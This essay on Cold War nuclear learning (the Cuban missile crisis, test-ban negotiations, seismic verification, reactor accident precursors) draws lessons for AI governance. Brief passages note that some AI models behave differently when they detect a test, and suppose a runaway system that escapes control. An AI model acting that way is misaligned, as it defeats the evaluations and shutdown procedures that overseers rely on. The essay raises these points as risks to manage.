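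Learning about force structure was harder because the two sides were competing directly. They did copy each other. The US Air Force, for instance, decided it could keep rail-mobile missiles in garrisons after seeing the Soviet Union do so. But this was simple learning that served the competition. Both militaries were also divided internally. In 1965 one Soviet general called it a dangerous illusion to think thermonuclear war could still serve political ends, while a lieutenant colonel warned that ruling out victory would lead to "moral disarmament".

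Beliefs also spread unevenly within the American government. In 1957 General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Strategic Air Command, told an official that if he saw Soviet planes massing for an attack, he would destroy them before they took off. When the official objected that this was not national policy, LeMay said it was *his* policy. Nye tells this story to show how much civilians and soldiers can differ in the lessons they draw from a new technology.

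### Why some safety techniques reached rivals

Each superpower had an interest in the other keeping control of its weapons. In December 1962 John McNaughton, a Pentagon lawyer, described permissive action links (PALs), the coded locks on nuclear weapons, in a public speech, partly so that Soviet officials would hear of them. American experts also discussed the locks with Soviet colleagues at scientific meetings. Soviet engineers who understood the principle could design their own locks, so the United States did not have to hand over a blueprint.

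Later techniques were harder to share. In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding examined when countries help their rivals keep nuclear weapons secure. Ding argues that rivals can share a simple technique by explaining the idea, but a complex one also requires practical know-how, which experts can convey only by working together. To do that, they have to trust one another with sensitive details, and that trust takes years to build.

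The American record is broadly consistent with this. In the 1990s American and Russian weapons laboratories worked closely together to guard nuclear materials, helped by contacts their scientists had made in the last years of the Cold War. China reportedly asked for help with locks in the same decade, and Washington refused. After 2001 the United States gave Pakistan training and security equipment, but apparently not advanced locks. American officials worried about revealing weapon secrets, and Pakistanis worried that an American lock might contain a hidden way to disable their bombs. Politics could explain these refusals just as well as complexity does, since Russia in the 1990s was also weaker and friendlier than the Soviet Union had been.

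RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) takes PALs as a precedent for AI and stresses how much cooperation depends on earlier contact between experts. But it warns that helping to make Chinese AI safer might also make it more capable, so it suggests that talks about risk management or incident reporting may be safer than technical cooperation. By Ding's reasoning, these are also the easiest things to share. A company can tell a rival that models behave differently when they detect a test, and the rival can look for the same behaviour in its own models. Teaching the rival's engineers to find such behaviour reliably might mean showing them how the company's own models work.

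The contacts may not last. China and the United States opened a joint nuclear security centre outside Beijing in 2016. NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, reports that strategic competition has since derailed official cooperation there. NTI and two Chinese organisations brought experts together at the centre in July 2026 to keep the conversation going.

### The arsenals kept growing

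The American and Soviet nuclear arsenals together more than doubled between 1962 and 1986, which suggests that the crisis did not persuade both governments that the arms race was the problem. In 1962 the United States had about 25,500 warheads and the Soviet Union about 3,300. The American stockpile rose to about 31,000 in 1967 and then declined, while the Soviet one grew to around 40,000 by 1986. Miller puts the combined peak that year at more than 70,000, but the US government's declassified figures put the American stockpile at about 23,000 at the time, so the total was probably closer to 63,000.

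Some Soviet officials drew the opposite lesson from Kennedy's. Vasily Kuznetsov, a deputy foreign minister, reportedly told an American negotiator soon afterwards that the United States would never be able to do this to the Soviet Union again. If the Soviet Union had backed down because it was weaker, the obvious remedy was to build up its forces. Nobody knows how much this reasoning added to the build-up that Soviet planners had already begun. Still, the crisis is a clear example of people drawing different lessons from the same event, as Knopf warned they might.

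The crisis matters little either way in Miller's explanation of the arms race. Each side wanted enough weapons for some to survive a surprise attack, and each also aimed at the other's weapons, so every new missile gave the rival another target. Planners expected the worst because new systems took years to build, and American politicians feared looking weaker. Even a leader who dreaded nuclear war could accept every step of this reasoning. By the 1960s both countries' armed forces were putting nuclear warheads on almost every kind of weapon, including artillery shells, land mines and a recoilless rifle that three soldiers could operate.

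India and Pakistan repeated the pattern, which suggests that more crises do not guarantee more restraint. Krepon writes in *Nuclear Learning* that both were receptive to a minimal deterrent after their 1998 nuclear tests. They then went through a series of frightening crises, and their nuclear plans expanded as the competition intensified.

In 1983 the superpowers were again in acute danger. That September a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. In November NATO held an exercise called Able Archer to rehearse the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons, and some Soviet forces went on higher alert. An American intelligence review concluded in 1990 that the United States might have inadvertently put relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger. Historians still disagree about how seriously Soviet leaders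 expected an attack. But twenty-one years after Cuba, the hotline had not removed the danger that one side would misread the other, and a single officer's judgement may again have mattered a great deal.

### Lessons drawn from luck

Many people came away from 1962 believing that skilful leaders can manage a nuclear crisis. McNamara reportedly said soon afterwards that there was no longer any such thing as strategy, only crisis management. By the mid-1980s he was challenging the idea of crisis management itself, according to the Cold War International History Project's *CWIHP Bulletin* (2024). Marine Corps University's *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* finds that recent historians' accounts also tend to treat the outcome as a lucky draw and a near-catastrophe rather than an American victory.

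Philosophers use the term "resultant luck" for luck in how things turn out. Armed Forces Journal's *Luck in war* illustrates it with two drivers who behave identically, only one of whom causes serious harm. Likewise, the peaceful outcome of the 1962 crisis is weak evidence that it was well under control.

One crisis that ends peacefully is weak evidence that such crises are safe. Suppose you consider two theories equally likely. On the first, such crises lead to war one time in a hundred, and on the second, one time in three. A peaceful ending has a 99 per cent chance on the first theory and a 67 per cent chance on the second, so after seeing one you should think the first theory about 60 per cent likely, up from 50. If the second theory is right, the chance of getting through three such crises without a war is only 30 per cent.

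The political scientist Scott Sagan searched American military records for evidence of luck. *The Limits of Safety* (1993) describes how, on 25 October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at an intruder climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. At a base in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off a different alarm, the signal for fighters armed with nuclear missiles to take off. An officer drove onto the runway, flashing his lights, to stop them. Sagan argued that military organisations often failed to learn from such events because reporting them fully would have damaged reputations and careers. So the Americans, like the Soviets after B-59, kept quiet about some dangerous incidents.

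Pelopidas (2017), in *The unbearable lightness of luck*, treats overconfidence in the control of nuclear weapons as a danger. He doubts the assumption, common among scholars, that the presence of nuclear weapons automatically frightens leaders into caution. He finds that some sources of overconfidence are especially acute in France, which did not experience the crisis as the United States and the Soviet Union did. In *Remembering the Cuban Missile Crisis with humility*, written for the European Leadership Network, he observes that countries call the event by different names, including the October crisis and the Caribbean crisis, and concludes that there was never a universal awareness of how vulnerable everyone was.

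Defenders of deterrence can reasonably reply that fear made the leaders cautious, so less depended on luck. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, later argued that a few Soviet bombs had been enough to deter the United States, despite its enormous superiority in numbers. Fear probably did make Kennedy and Khrushchev cautious, and both retreated from their first demands. But the argument is much less reassuring about a submarine captain who believed that the war had already started. Pelopidas (2020), in *Power, luck, and scholarly responsibility at the end of the world(s)*, notes that political and military leaders have long acknowledged the role of luck in avoiding nuclear war, while scholars have failed to account for it.

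People also interpreted the crisis through history they already knew. On 19 October 1962 LeMay told Kennedy that a blockade was almost as bad as the appeasement at Munich. Robert Kennedy compared a surprise air strike to Pearl Harbor. The president told the public on 22 October that the 1930s had taught a clear lesson about unchecked aggression, yet he settled the crisis partly by promising to remove American missiles from Turkey. Because he kept that promise secret, Americans thought he had won by standing firm, and the crisis seemed to confirm the lesson of Munich. Glaeser's other theme, the influence of elections on foreign policy, helps explain the secrecy, since the crisis ended nine days before the congressional elections.

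That mistaken lesson may have contributed to deaths in Vietnam. Cyrus Vance, deputy defence secretary under President Johnson, later said that officials had seen a gradual use of force succeed in Cuba and expected it to succeed in Vietnam too. They were learning from experience, but the public account of the crisis left out half of the bargain that ended it.

An AI incident could mislead people in similar ways. If a company stopped a runaway system after secretly paying a ransom or accepting help from a rival, other companies might conclude that their own shutdown procedures would be enough. To learn the right lesson, people would need the full account, and they would need it in less than thirty years.

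### What the crisis is evidence for

The two leaders, at least, changed their stated beliefs. The best evidence is their letters, in which both admitted they feared losing control, though this did not help them bargain. Such changes were much less common among their advisers and generals. Krepon, who interviewed several generations of arms control specialists, found that few of the people in his history of the subject ever changed their views.

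The rules changed too, but mostly where neither side had to give up a military advantage, as with the teletype hotline. Limits on missiles did require that, and the first of them took another ten years. The hotline has also lasted better than the limits on weapons. Later governments modernised it and used it in other crises, beginning with the Arab–Israeli war of 1967. In 2025 a task force at Harvard's Belfer Center warned that the last strategic arms agreement between the United States and Russia was about to expire.

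International institutions learned little from the crisis. UN Secretary-General U Thant proposed a pause that gave both leaders time, and a UN-backed disarmament committee in Geneva later gave negotiators somewhere to discuss the hotline. But the hotline connected two capitals and gave the UN no new role. The AI incident channel that the United States and China announced in 2026 is also an arrangement between two governments.

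EastWest Institute's *Controlling Cyber Conflict* points out that states needed about two decades to reach their first cooperative nuclear agreements, and that the first arms control treaty came only after the Cuban missile crisis. This timing supports the view that institutions learn from shocks. The crisis killed very few people, so a shock does not have to be a disaster, but it did have to terrify the people making the decisions. Institutions would learn less from an AI near miss that only engineers noticed.

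The case for gradual learning rests on what happened before October. Years of weapons tests and studies had persuaded both leaders that they could not win a nuclear war, and without that belief they might have fought one. Schelling's proposal and Agnew's inspection had also given governments measures to adopt. Nye combines the two views. He describes learning as "lumpy and discontinuous", with crises helping large organisations to make sense of varied experience. But he adds that rivals can learn to cooperate through repeated dealings.

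The growth of the arsenals is the strongest evidence for the view that conflicting interests are the obstacle. The two governments cooperated readily on accidents and proliferation, where they wanted the same thing, but kept competing where one side's gain was the other's loss. Both leaders in 1962 could also see that backing down would make them safer, whereas in the AI race that Tan models, a side that backs down alone is no safer. An AI crisis as frightening as the Cuban one might therefore produce a hotline for AI incidents within a year without changing the race.

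## What the test-ban talks show about agreement without a disaster

Governments had argued about nuclear tests for nine years before the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning most of them in August 1963, though people often credit the treaty, and the hotline agreement signed weeks earlier, to the Cuban missile crisis. It took governments another thirty-three years to agree on a ban that covered every test. Negotiators worked from measurements of fallout, recordings of earthquakes, and disputed estimates of how well a government could hide an explosion.

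### How fallout became a political problem

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The explosion was equivalent to 15 million tonnes of TNT, about a thousand times the Hiroshima bomb and more than twice what the designers had expected. Radioactive ash fell on inhabited islands and on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. All 23 of its crew fell ill, and one died that September.

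A month after the Bravo explosion, India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a "standstill agreement" on testing. Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, in *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, describe this as the first international initiative to limit tests. Bravo was a focusing event in Birkland's sense. It made fallout a political problem even in countries without nuclear weapons, although it was not a disaster on the scale people feared from such weapons.

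The US Atomic Energy Commission, which built and tested the bombs, denied that fallout harmed anyone's health. According to the National Security Archive (2003), the commission's internal studies had raised questions about strontium-90, a radioactive substance that was getting into food. In 2001 a government study tentatively concluded that fallout from the tests of the 1950s might have caused more than 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States. President Eisenhower was interested in halting the tests, partly for the sake of his country's image. "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers," he told his advisers in May 1954. But the commission's chairman and senior Pentagon officials thought the United States had to keep testing to stay ahead, and Eisenhower was reluctant to overrule them.

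In December 1955 the UN General Assembly created the Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR), with members from fifteen countries, including both superpowers. The American government supported it partly because it hoped a scientific inquiry would weaken demands for a test ban. The committee gathered measurements from around the world and reported in August 1958 that even very small doses of radiation might cause genetic harm. It did not adopt a Soviet proposal to call for an end to testing, and left that decision to governments. But scientists from both blocs had agreed on a description of the danger, which is what Knopf calls factual learning. The UN Panel on AI could likewise produce findings that rival governments accept, even if those governments support it for their own reasons.

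### The experts' conference and the moratorium

The three nuclear powers carried out 231 tests in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958. At the end of March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing, which put pressure on Washington to do the same. Eisenhower and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, first wanted to know whether they could catch a country that cheated. They and Khrushchev agreed to put that question to a conference of scientists.

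The Conference of Experts met in Geneva that summer, with delegates from four Western and four communist countries. They studied how to detect distant explosions by collecting radioactive particles from the air and by recording sound waves, radio signals and vibrations in the ground. In August they reported that about 170 stations on land and ten on ships could detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton (a thousand tonnes of TNT) and 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The experts did not make clear who would staff the stations or how to decide whether a suspicious tremor justified an inspection.

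The technical report was encouraging enough to help change the policy of a divided government, and the next day Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the others did. The moratorium began that autumn, and talks on a permanent ban opened in Geneva on 31 October.

But the report's evidence was weak, because the experts had good seismic records from only one underground nuclear explosion. After further American tests in October 1958, US scientists concluded that the conference had underestimated how hard it was to tell underground tests from earthquakes. The Soviet government resisted reopening the question. The American revision later turned out to be mistaken, according to the National Security Archive.

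Jacobson and Stein's *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (1966) draws on interviews with many of those involved, including Eisenhower. It suggests that in 1958 Eisenhower's scientific advisers may have let their hopes for a more orderly world influence their technical answers. They also gave their judgements as numbers, which could make the judgements look more precise than they were. An official without scientific training had little chance of noticing either problem.

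In the spring of 1960 negotiators came close to a treaty that would have banned all tests except small underground ones, which would have been under a moratorium. Then on 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory, and hopes of an agreement that month disappeared. The existing moratorium on testing lasted until 1 September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing during a crisis over West Berlin. That October it exploded a 50-megaton bomb, the largest ever. The two superpowers together tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

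The moratorium had stopped tests for almost three years, but neither side's military was convinced that it could do without testing. The armed forces were pressing both Khrushchev and Kennedy to resume, and neither leader had signed a treaty that forbade it.

### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

The main obstacle to a full ban was that nobody could reliably identify small underground tests from a distance. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, so seismometers on all sides first record a push away from the source. In an earthquake, two masses of rock slip past each other, so stations in some directions first record a push and others a pull. The slip also produces stronger shear waves, which shake the rock from side to side, and usually stronger surface waves. Depth also helps distinguish the two, since many earthquakes start far deeper than anyone can drill.

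These clues are harder to read in smaller events. Wind, sea waves and traffic constantly shake the ground slightly, and this noise can hide the first movement of a weak signal. Earthquakes also become roughly ten times as common with each one-unit drop in magnitude, so a network that picks up weaker signals records many more earthquakes. Seismologists could therefore often detect an event without being able to tell whether it was an earthquake or an explosion. Jacobson and Stein note that American officials struggled to get delegates from neutral countries to appreciate the difference between detecting an event and identifying it.

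A government could also try to muffle a test. In 1959 American physicists calculated that setting off a bomb in a large enough underground cavity could weaken the signal by a factor of up to 300, because the explosion would press on the walls too gently to crush the rock. This technique, called decoupling, weakened the signal by a factor of about 70 when the United States tried it with a small nuclear device in a Mississippi salt dome in 1966. Opponents of a ban had found a real way to cheat, but they had overestimated how well it would work. A government that used it would also have to dig a huge cavity in secret.

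### Three inspections or eight

The only sure proof of an underground nuclear test was radioactive debris from the site, so the United States insisted on the right to send inspectors. In the early 1960s it generally asked for twenty inspections a year on Soviet territory, enough to check a fifth of the tremors that instruments could not identify. The Soviet Union usually offered three, and in late 1961 it withdrew that offer.

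Suppose there are 100 unidentified tremors a year, five of them are secret tests, and inspectors choose which ones to visit at random. With twenty inspections, the chance of visiting at least one test site is about 68 per cent. It falls to 35 per cent with eight inspections and 14 per cent with three. Inspectors could improve their odds by choosing the most suspicious tremors, but they might still visit a test site and find nothing, which Swedish scientists thought quite likely. Seismologists could help estimate such odds, but they could not determine what odds would deter the Soviet government or satisfy the US Senate.

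After the Cuban missile crisis the two sides came closer, partly through a misunderstanding. In October 1962 Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, privately told Fedorov, a Soviet scientist he knew, that Washington could probably reduce its demand if Moscow accepted a small number of inspections. The chief American negotiator, Arthur Dean, later said he had told a Soviet diplomat that the number would be eight to ten. Khrushchev apparently understood that three would be enough. By his own account, he persuaded his Council of Ministers to agree, and in December he wrote to Kennedy offering two or three.

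Kennedy was pleased that Khrushchev had again accepted inspections in principle, but replied that his own negotiator had only ever mentioned eight to ten. Kennedy was later willing to consider six or even five, but Khrushchev would not go above three. The friendship between two scientists had helped to restart the talks, but it may also have given Khrushchev a false idea of what the Americans would accept.

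Both governments also had motives that had little to do with seismology. Eisenhower saw inspection as a way to open up Soviet society. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". Each side used science selectively. The Soviet Union at first defended the 1958 report while the Western powers argued that new data had made it outdated, and by March 1962 they had swapped positions. Better instruments could reduce the number of inspections needed but not eliminate them, and a government with something to hide might object to even one.

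### What the powers gave up in 1963

Negotiators could avoid the dispute over inspections by leaving underground tests out of the ban. Tests in the atmosphere spread radioactive particles and pressure waves across borders, so governments could detect them without entering each other's territory. Senator Albert Gore suggested a partial ban in November 1958, and the United States proposed versions of it in 1959, 1961 and 1962. At the Geneva disarmament talks in March 1962, Brazil's foreign minister argued that countries should immediately stop the kinds of tests they could already detect and identify. Khrushchev rejected the idea until the late spring of 1963, but in July negotiators in Moscow settled the text in less than two weeks. On 5 August the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which forbids nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer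 space and under water.

They then tested more than before. The table below uses the standard tallies, which count by calendar year, so the right-hand column includes a few American tests from the months before the treaty.

| Country | Tests up to the end of 1962 | Tests from 1963 onwards |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 300 | 730 |
| Soviet Union | 221 | 494 |
| United Kingdom | 23 | 22 |

About 70 per cent of the three countries' tests therefore came after 1962, almost all of them underground. Ringdal and colleagues mention two very large underground tests, an American one of nearly five megatons in 1971 and a Soviet one of four megatons in 1973.

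These figures strongly support the view that the powers gave up little by agreeing to the treaty. Jacobson and Stein add that by late 1962 both sides seemed to be losing interest in atmospheric tests, because they were nearing the limits of what they could learn from them. America's most senior officers, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, accepted the treaty only on conditions that protected the testing programme. Both governments also hoped to use the treaty against China. Washington wanted to put pressure on China's bomb programme, and the American negotiator Averell Harriman thought Moscow wanted to isolate China. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, judges that the treaty did little to limit the superpowers' arms race but slowed the spread of nuclear weapons by making tests more expensive.

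An agreement can do a great deal of good even when its parties give up little. UNSCEAR later estimated that the average person's yearly radiation dose from fallout peaked in 1963 at about a twentieth of the natural background and then fell steadily, although France kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. Not everyone at the time thought the United States was giving up little under the treaty. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs had argued that the country could keep its superiority only by testing "in all environments".

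Fear of fallout explains why governments wanted to stop atmospheric tests in particular, but not why they took nine years to do it. The Cuban missile crisis explains the timing better. In the letters that ended it, Kennedy and Khrushchev both said they hoped to resolve the test-ban issue, and most of the analysts whom Jacobson and Stein consulted thought the crisis was an important cause of the later change in Soviet policy. Yet months after the crisis, the two leaders still could not agree on the full ban that both said they wanted. Fear had not made it easier to tell a small explosion from an earthquake, nor had it made Khrushchev willing to admit more inspectors.

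The 1963 treaty is therefore only modest evidence for gradual learning. Years of research and negotiation had shown which tests governments could ban without inspectors, and the powers then gave up the tests they needed least. An AI agreement might begin similarly, with limits on the very large data centres that satellites can photograph. The test ban suggests that some developers would then move dangerous work to places the agreement did not cover.

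### Twenty years of trial runs

Scientists kept working on the problem the treaty had left out. In 1959 an American panel had recommended a large research programme on earthquakes and how to detect explosions. By 1970 the US government had spent about $450 million on it and installed 125 standard seismic stations in more than 60 countries. Ringdal and colleagues, longtime researchers at the Norwegian research centre NORSAR, write that the United States paid for a huge group of seismometers in southern Norway, where the rock carried signals from Soviet test sites especially well.

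A signal reaches each seismometer in such a group, called an array, at a slightly different moment. If analysts shift the recordings to line up the signal and then add them together, the signal gets stronger while the random noise partly cancels out. Ideally, the signal-to-noise ratio improves by the square root of the number of seismometers, so 25 seismometers improve it fivefold. In the 1980s NORSAR built a much smaller array for recording events up to 3,000 kilometres away, and other countries copied the design.

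A monitoring network also had to work across borders, which no single country could test. In July 1976, on a Swedish proposal, the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts to plan how countries could exchange seismic data. The group had no power to negotiate a treaty, and for most of its twenty years countries were not negotiating a comprehensive test ban. It had a long mandate and could choose its own leaders, and research institutes in many countries contributed staff and equipment.

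The group ran three trials. In the first, in 1984, countries mainly exchanged summary measurements, such as a wave's arrival time and strength, according to Console in *The GSE Story*. Each government therefore had to trust what others had read off their own instruments. In August 1986, under Gorbachev, the Soviet Union proposed exchanging complete recordings, which scientists elsewhere could analyse for themselves. In the second trial, from April to June 1991, 34 countries exchanged such recordings. The third trial, with 60 countries, began full operation in January 1995 and became the model for the seismic part of a permanent network.

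Scientists learned from the trials how to make the system work, and governments practiced sharing data with rivals before they had to rely on it. But progress also depended on politics. The Soviet proposal of 1986 followed a change of leader, and a treaty became possible only after the Cold War had ended.

### The comprehensive treaty and the dispute over Lop Nur

The Soviet Union announced a testing moratorium in October 1991, the United States followed in 1992, and treaty talks began in Geneva in 1994. Under their mandate, quoted by the Acronym Institute, negotiators had to take the expert group's work into account. The talks ended in August 1996 without the unanimous agreement the Geneva conference required, largely because India objected. Supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on 10 September by 158 votes to 3, with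 five abstentions.

No accident or crisis immediately preceded this treaty, which makes it better evidence for gradual learning than the 1963 treaty. But countries' interests had also changed. The superpowers were no longer racing each other, and the United States had data from more than a thousand tests and powerful computers for simulating new ones. India complained that the treaty would preserve the advantages of countries that had already finished testing.

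The treaty has not taken legal effect. Forty-four named countries must ratify it first, and nine have not, including the United States, China and India. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. But most countries behave as if it applied. Since 1996 only India, Pakistan and North Korea have openly tested nuclear weapons, and Ringdal and colleagues report that the monitoring network detected all those tests.

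The treaty's organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, runs the network provisionally. By February 2026 it had certified 307 of a planned 337 facilities (CTBTO, 2026). The facilities can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes or more, a tenth of the five kilotons that the experts of 1958 had hoped to detect underground. The network also detects sound waves in the oceans and the air and samples the air for radioactive material.

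In October 2025 President Trump said he had ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) notes that a different department tests nuclear weapons, and that later statements by officials did not clarify whether he meant explosions. In February 2026 the US government accused China of secretly setting off a nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020. *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (Brumfiel, 2026) reports that a station in Kazakhstan recorded a magnitude 2.75 event, which the American official Christopher Yeaw placed at Lop Nur, China's main test site. According to the Deep Cuts Commission, a group of arms control experts, Yeaw also said China had used decoupling to hide the explosion.

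The difficulty is much the same as in 1959. A magnitude of 2.75 corresponds to roughly five tonnes of TNT, by a formula seismologists use for explosions in hard rock. If a cavity had muffled the explosion by a factor of 70, the same reading would mean nearly 400 tonnes. The reading could also have come from an earthquake. The CTBTO said that its network had detected two very small events, twelve seconds apart, and that it could not determine their cause from these data alone. The Deep Cuts Commission adds that their estimated locations were more than 100 kilometres from the edge of the old test site. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) denied the charge, citing an earlier CTBTO statement that the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test.

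The treaty would allow inspectors to visit a suspicious site, but only once it is in force. Countries that have not ratified it therefore lack the means to settle their own dispute. Until then, each government can interpret the ambiguous signal in its own way. RIA Novosti's *МИД прокомментировал заявления США о подготовке к ядерным испытаниям* (2026) quotes the Russian foreign ministry's warning in September that American statements about preparing for tests threatened the moratorium. Research continues even as the agreement weakens. A week after that warning, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) described an American experiment with ordinary explosives that should make muffled tests easier to recognise.

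### What the experts could do, and what they could not

Governments changed their stated beliefs most about fallout. In the 1950s the US government denied that fallout was harmful, but in 1963 it cited the danger to children as a reason for the treaty. Governments also came to agree more closely on what instruments could detect. The evidence that they changed their minds about the arms race is much weaker, since they kept designing and testing new weapons for almost thirty more years.

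The rules on nuclear testing changed in 1963 and, less completely, in 1996. The 1963 ban on atmospheric tests has lasted more than sixty years, and even France and China, which never signed it, eventually stopped testing in the atmosphere. The wider 1996 ban has survived by custom for about thirty years, though it may not survive much longer. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) warns that if the United States tested again, other countries would probably follow. The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026) reports that a shortage of funds also threatens the monitoring effort.

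The experts gave governments a way to check each other's promises, which no crisis could have supplied. A frightened leader can order a hotline in a few months, but it took decades of routine work to learn how rock in different regions carries vibrations and to get 60 countries to run compatible equipment. When the politics changed in the 1990s, negotiators already had the kind of ready-made solution that Kingdon's model requires, so they did not have to design a seismic network from nothing.

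Public alarm also helped produce the experts. When Krepon asked arms control specialists how they had entered the field, they usually described a period of public fear, such as the one over fallout from testing. Gradual learning is hard to separate from learning from shocks if a frightening event leads a student to spend decades studying seismology.

But the experts' technical knowledge could not settle how much risk of cheating a government should accept, and when they tried to settle it, they were making a political judgement. They also could not make the Senate ratify a treaty or stop a government from interpreting an unclear signal to suit itself. The 1996 treaty reflects some of these limits because, as Ringdal and colleagues point out, its member states, rather than its technical staff, must judge whether someone has broken it.

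The seismologists also had advantages that AI researchers lack. They could check their methods against more than two thousand nuclear explosions and far more earthquakes, but nobody has a comparable record of AI systems escaping human control. Some AI systems also already behave differently when they detect a test, a problem that seismologists did not face when measuring rock.

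## What reactor accidents changed, and what was known before them

Nuclear power stations have had many more faults than disasters, so their operators have had many chances to learn without a disaster. They often missed those chances. Before the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, engineers had identified the weakness that later caused the damage. Each accident also had at least one precursor, an earlier, smaller event with similar causes, though Fukushima's precursors happened in other countries.

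The accidents may still have been necessary to make anyone act. We can check this fairly directly, because governments had debated many of the same reforms before the accidents and rejected some of them.

### A valve that had stuck before

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a power station in Ohio. Reactors of this type keep their cooling water under high pressure so that it stays liquid, and the valve lets out steam if the pressure rises too far. While it was open the reactor lost coolant. But steam bubbles elsewhere in the system pushed water up into the tank that the operators' gauge measured, so the gauge showed the level rising. The operators concluded that the reactor had too much water and turned down the emergency pumps. Luckily the reactor was running at only 9 per cent of full power, and after about twenty minutes the operators shut a second valve and stopped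 the leak.

According to the Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island*, both the manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, and the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), investigated the incident. But neither told other power companies what their operators should do if the same thing happened at their plants.

Some of the manufacturer's own engineers had tried to get its customers warned. Devanney's *A Little Background*, a blunt and opinionated account, describes how an engineer named Joe Kelly suggested in November 1977 that the company tell them. The training department replied that the Davis-Besse operators had done the right thing, since everything had come out fine. Dillon and Tinsley found a similar reaction to lucky escapes in their experiments. In February 1978 Bert Dunn, who was in charge of emergency cooling, sent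 a stronger memo. The Kemeny Commission quotes an internal memo warning that if the Davis-Besse incident had happened at full power, it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the core would have been uncovered.

An NRC official and an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned power company, separately spotted the same danger. The manufacturer took nine months to answer the engineer. Valves of this kind had stuck open nine times at its plants, but it had not told its customers. One had stuck at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, a year before the accident. The owners responded by adding a control-room light, but it showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, not whether it had closed.

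On 28 March 1979 the valve at Three Mile Island stuck open while the reactor was close to full power. The operators trusted the light, saw the water level rising, and cut the flow from the emergency pumps from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. More than a hundred alarms went off, and the operators had no way to silence the unimportant ones. Coolant escaped for over two hours and much of the core melted, though the building contained nearly all the radioactive material. The Kemeny Commission concluded that the core would have survived, even with the valve open, if the operators had left the pumps alone. It also noted that a 1974 government study had found small leaks like this one much more likely than the huge pipe breaks that regulators worried about. By the time of the accident, American reactors had run for a combined 400 years or more, long enough that an accident of this kind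 was to be expected on the study's figures.

### The industry starts inspecting itself

American power companies reacted quickly because the accident threatened all of them. Customers around the world ordered eight new reactors in 1979 and cancelled fourteen. That spring, before any official inquiry had reported, company executives began planning the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which would inspect its own members' plants. The Kemeny Commission refers to INPO as "recently created", although WANO's *our history* presents INPO as a response to the commission's recommendations.

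INPO's chairman, William Lee, explained its purpose to the regulator in March 1980. In the transcript, NRC's *Progress, Status & Plans of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1980), he admits that the industry had "equated safety with compliance with regulation" and had learned that this was wrong. This change in stated beliefs was awkward to admit to the regulator. INPO had a first-year budget of $11 million and planned to send teams to every plant to watch how people worked and compare it with the best practice elsewhere. Member companies lent it experienced engineers, who would take home what they had seen at other plants.

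INPO could not fine anyone, so it relied on pressure from other companies and on financial incentives. Lee told the NRC that a new insurance fund, which would pay for replacement electricity after an accident, would eventually cover only companies that INPO had certified. According to a presentation published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, some members challenged INPO during its first five years, and the industry responded by giving it more authority. INPO's ratings came to affect insurance premiums, and its pressure can lead a company to shut down a plant. It keeps its reports confidential, which encourages companies to be frank but prevents outsiders from checking whether INPO is too lenient.

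The change has lasted more than forty years, though with lapses. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant found that leaking acid had eaten through about fifteen centimetres of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The damage had been building up for years, and neither INPO nor the regulator had caught it.

AI companies share one of the conditions that made INPO possible, since a disaster at one company would probably bring restrictions on the others. But American power companies mostly sold electricity in separate territories, so they had little to lose by showing each other their mistakes. AI companies compete for the same customers and researchers.

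### What governments had agreed before Chernobyl

Three Mile Island changed much less at the international level. Sigvard Eklund, who headed the IAEA, proposed treaties that would require governments to report nuclear accidents promptly and help one another deal with them. The agency's governing board, made up of member states, rejected the proposal. As Fischer recounts in *History of the IAEA*, the board thought clear guidelines would be enough. France, West Germany, Canada and Britain stressed that safety was each country's own responsibility.

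The IAEA's board had long been reluctant to give the agency authority over safety. The agency's founding statute had allowed it to inspect the safety of projects it assisted, but it carried out only a few such inspections, and in 1976 the board replaced them with advisory visits that needed the host's consent. The agency had begun writing a full set of reactor safety codes in 1974, but the board decided that these would be recommendations, and it rejected binding rules again in the 1980s.

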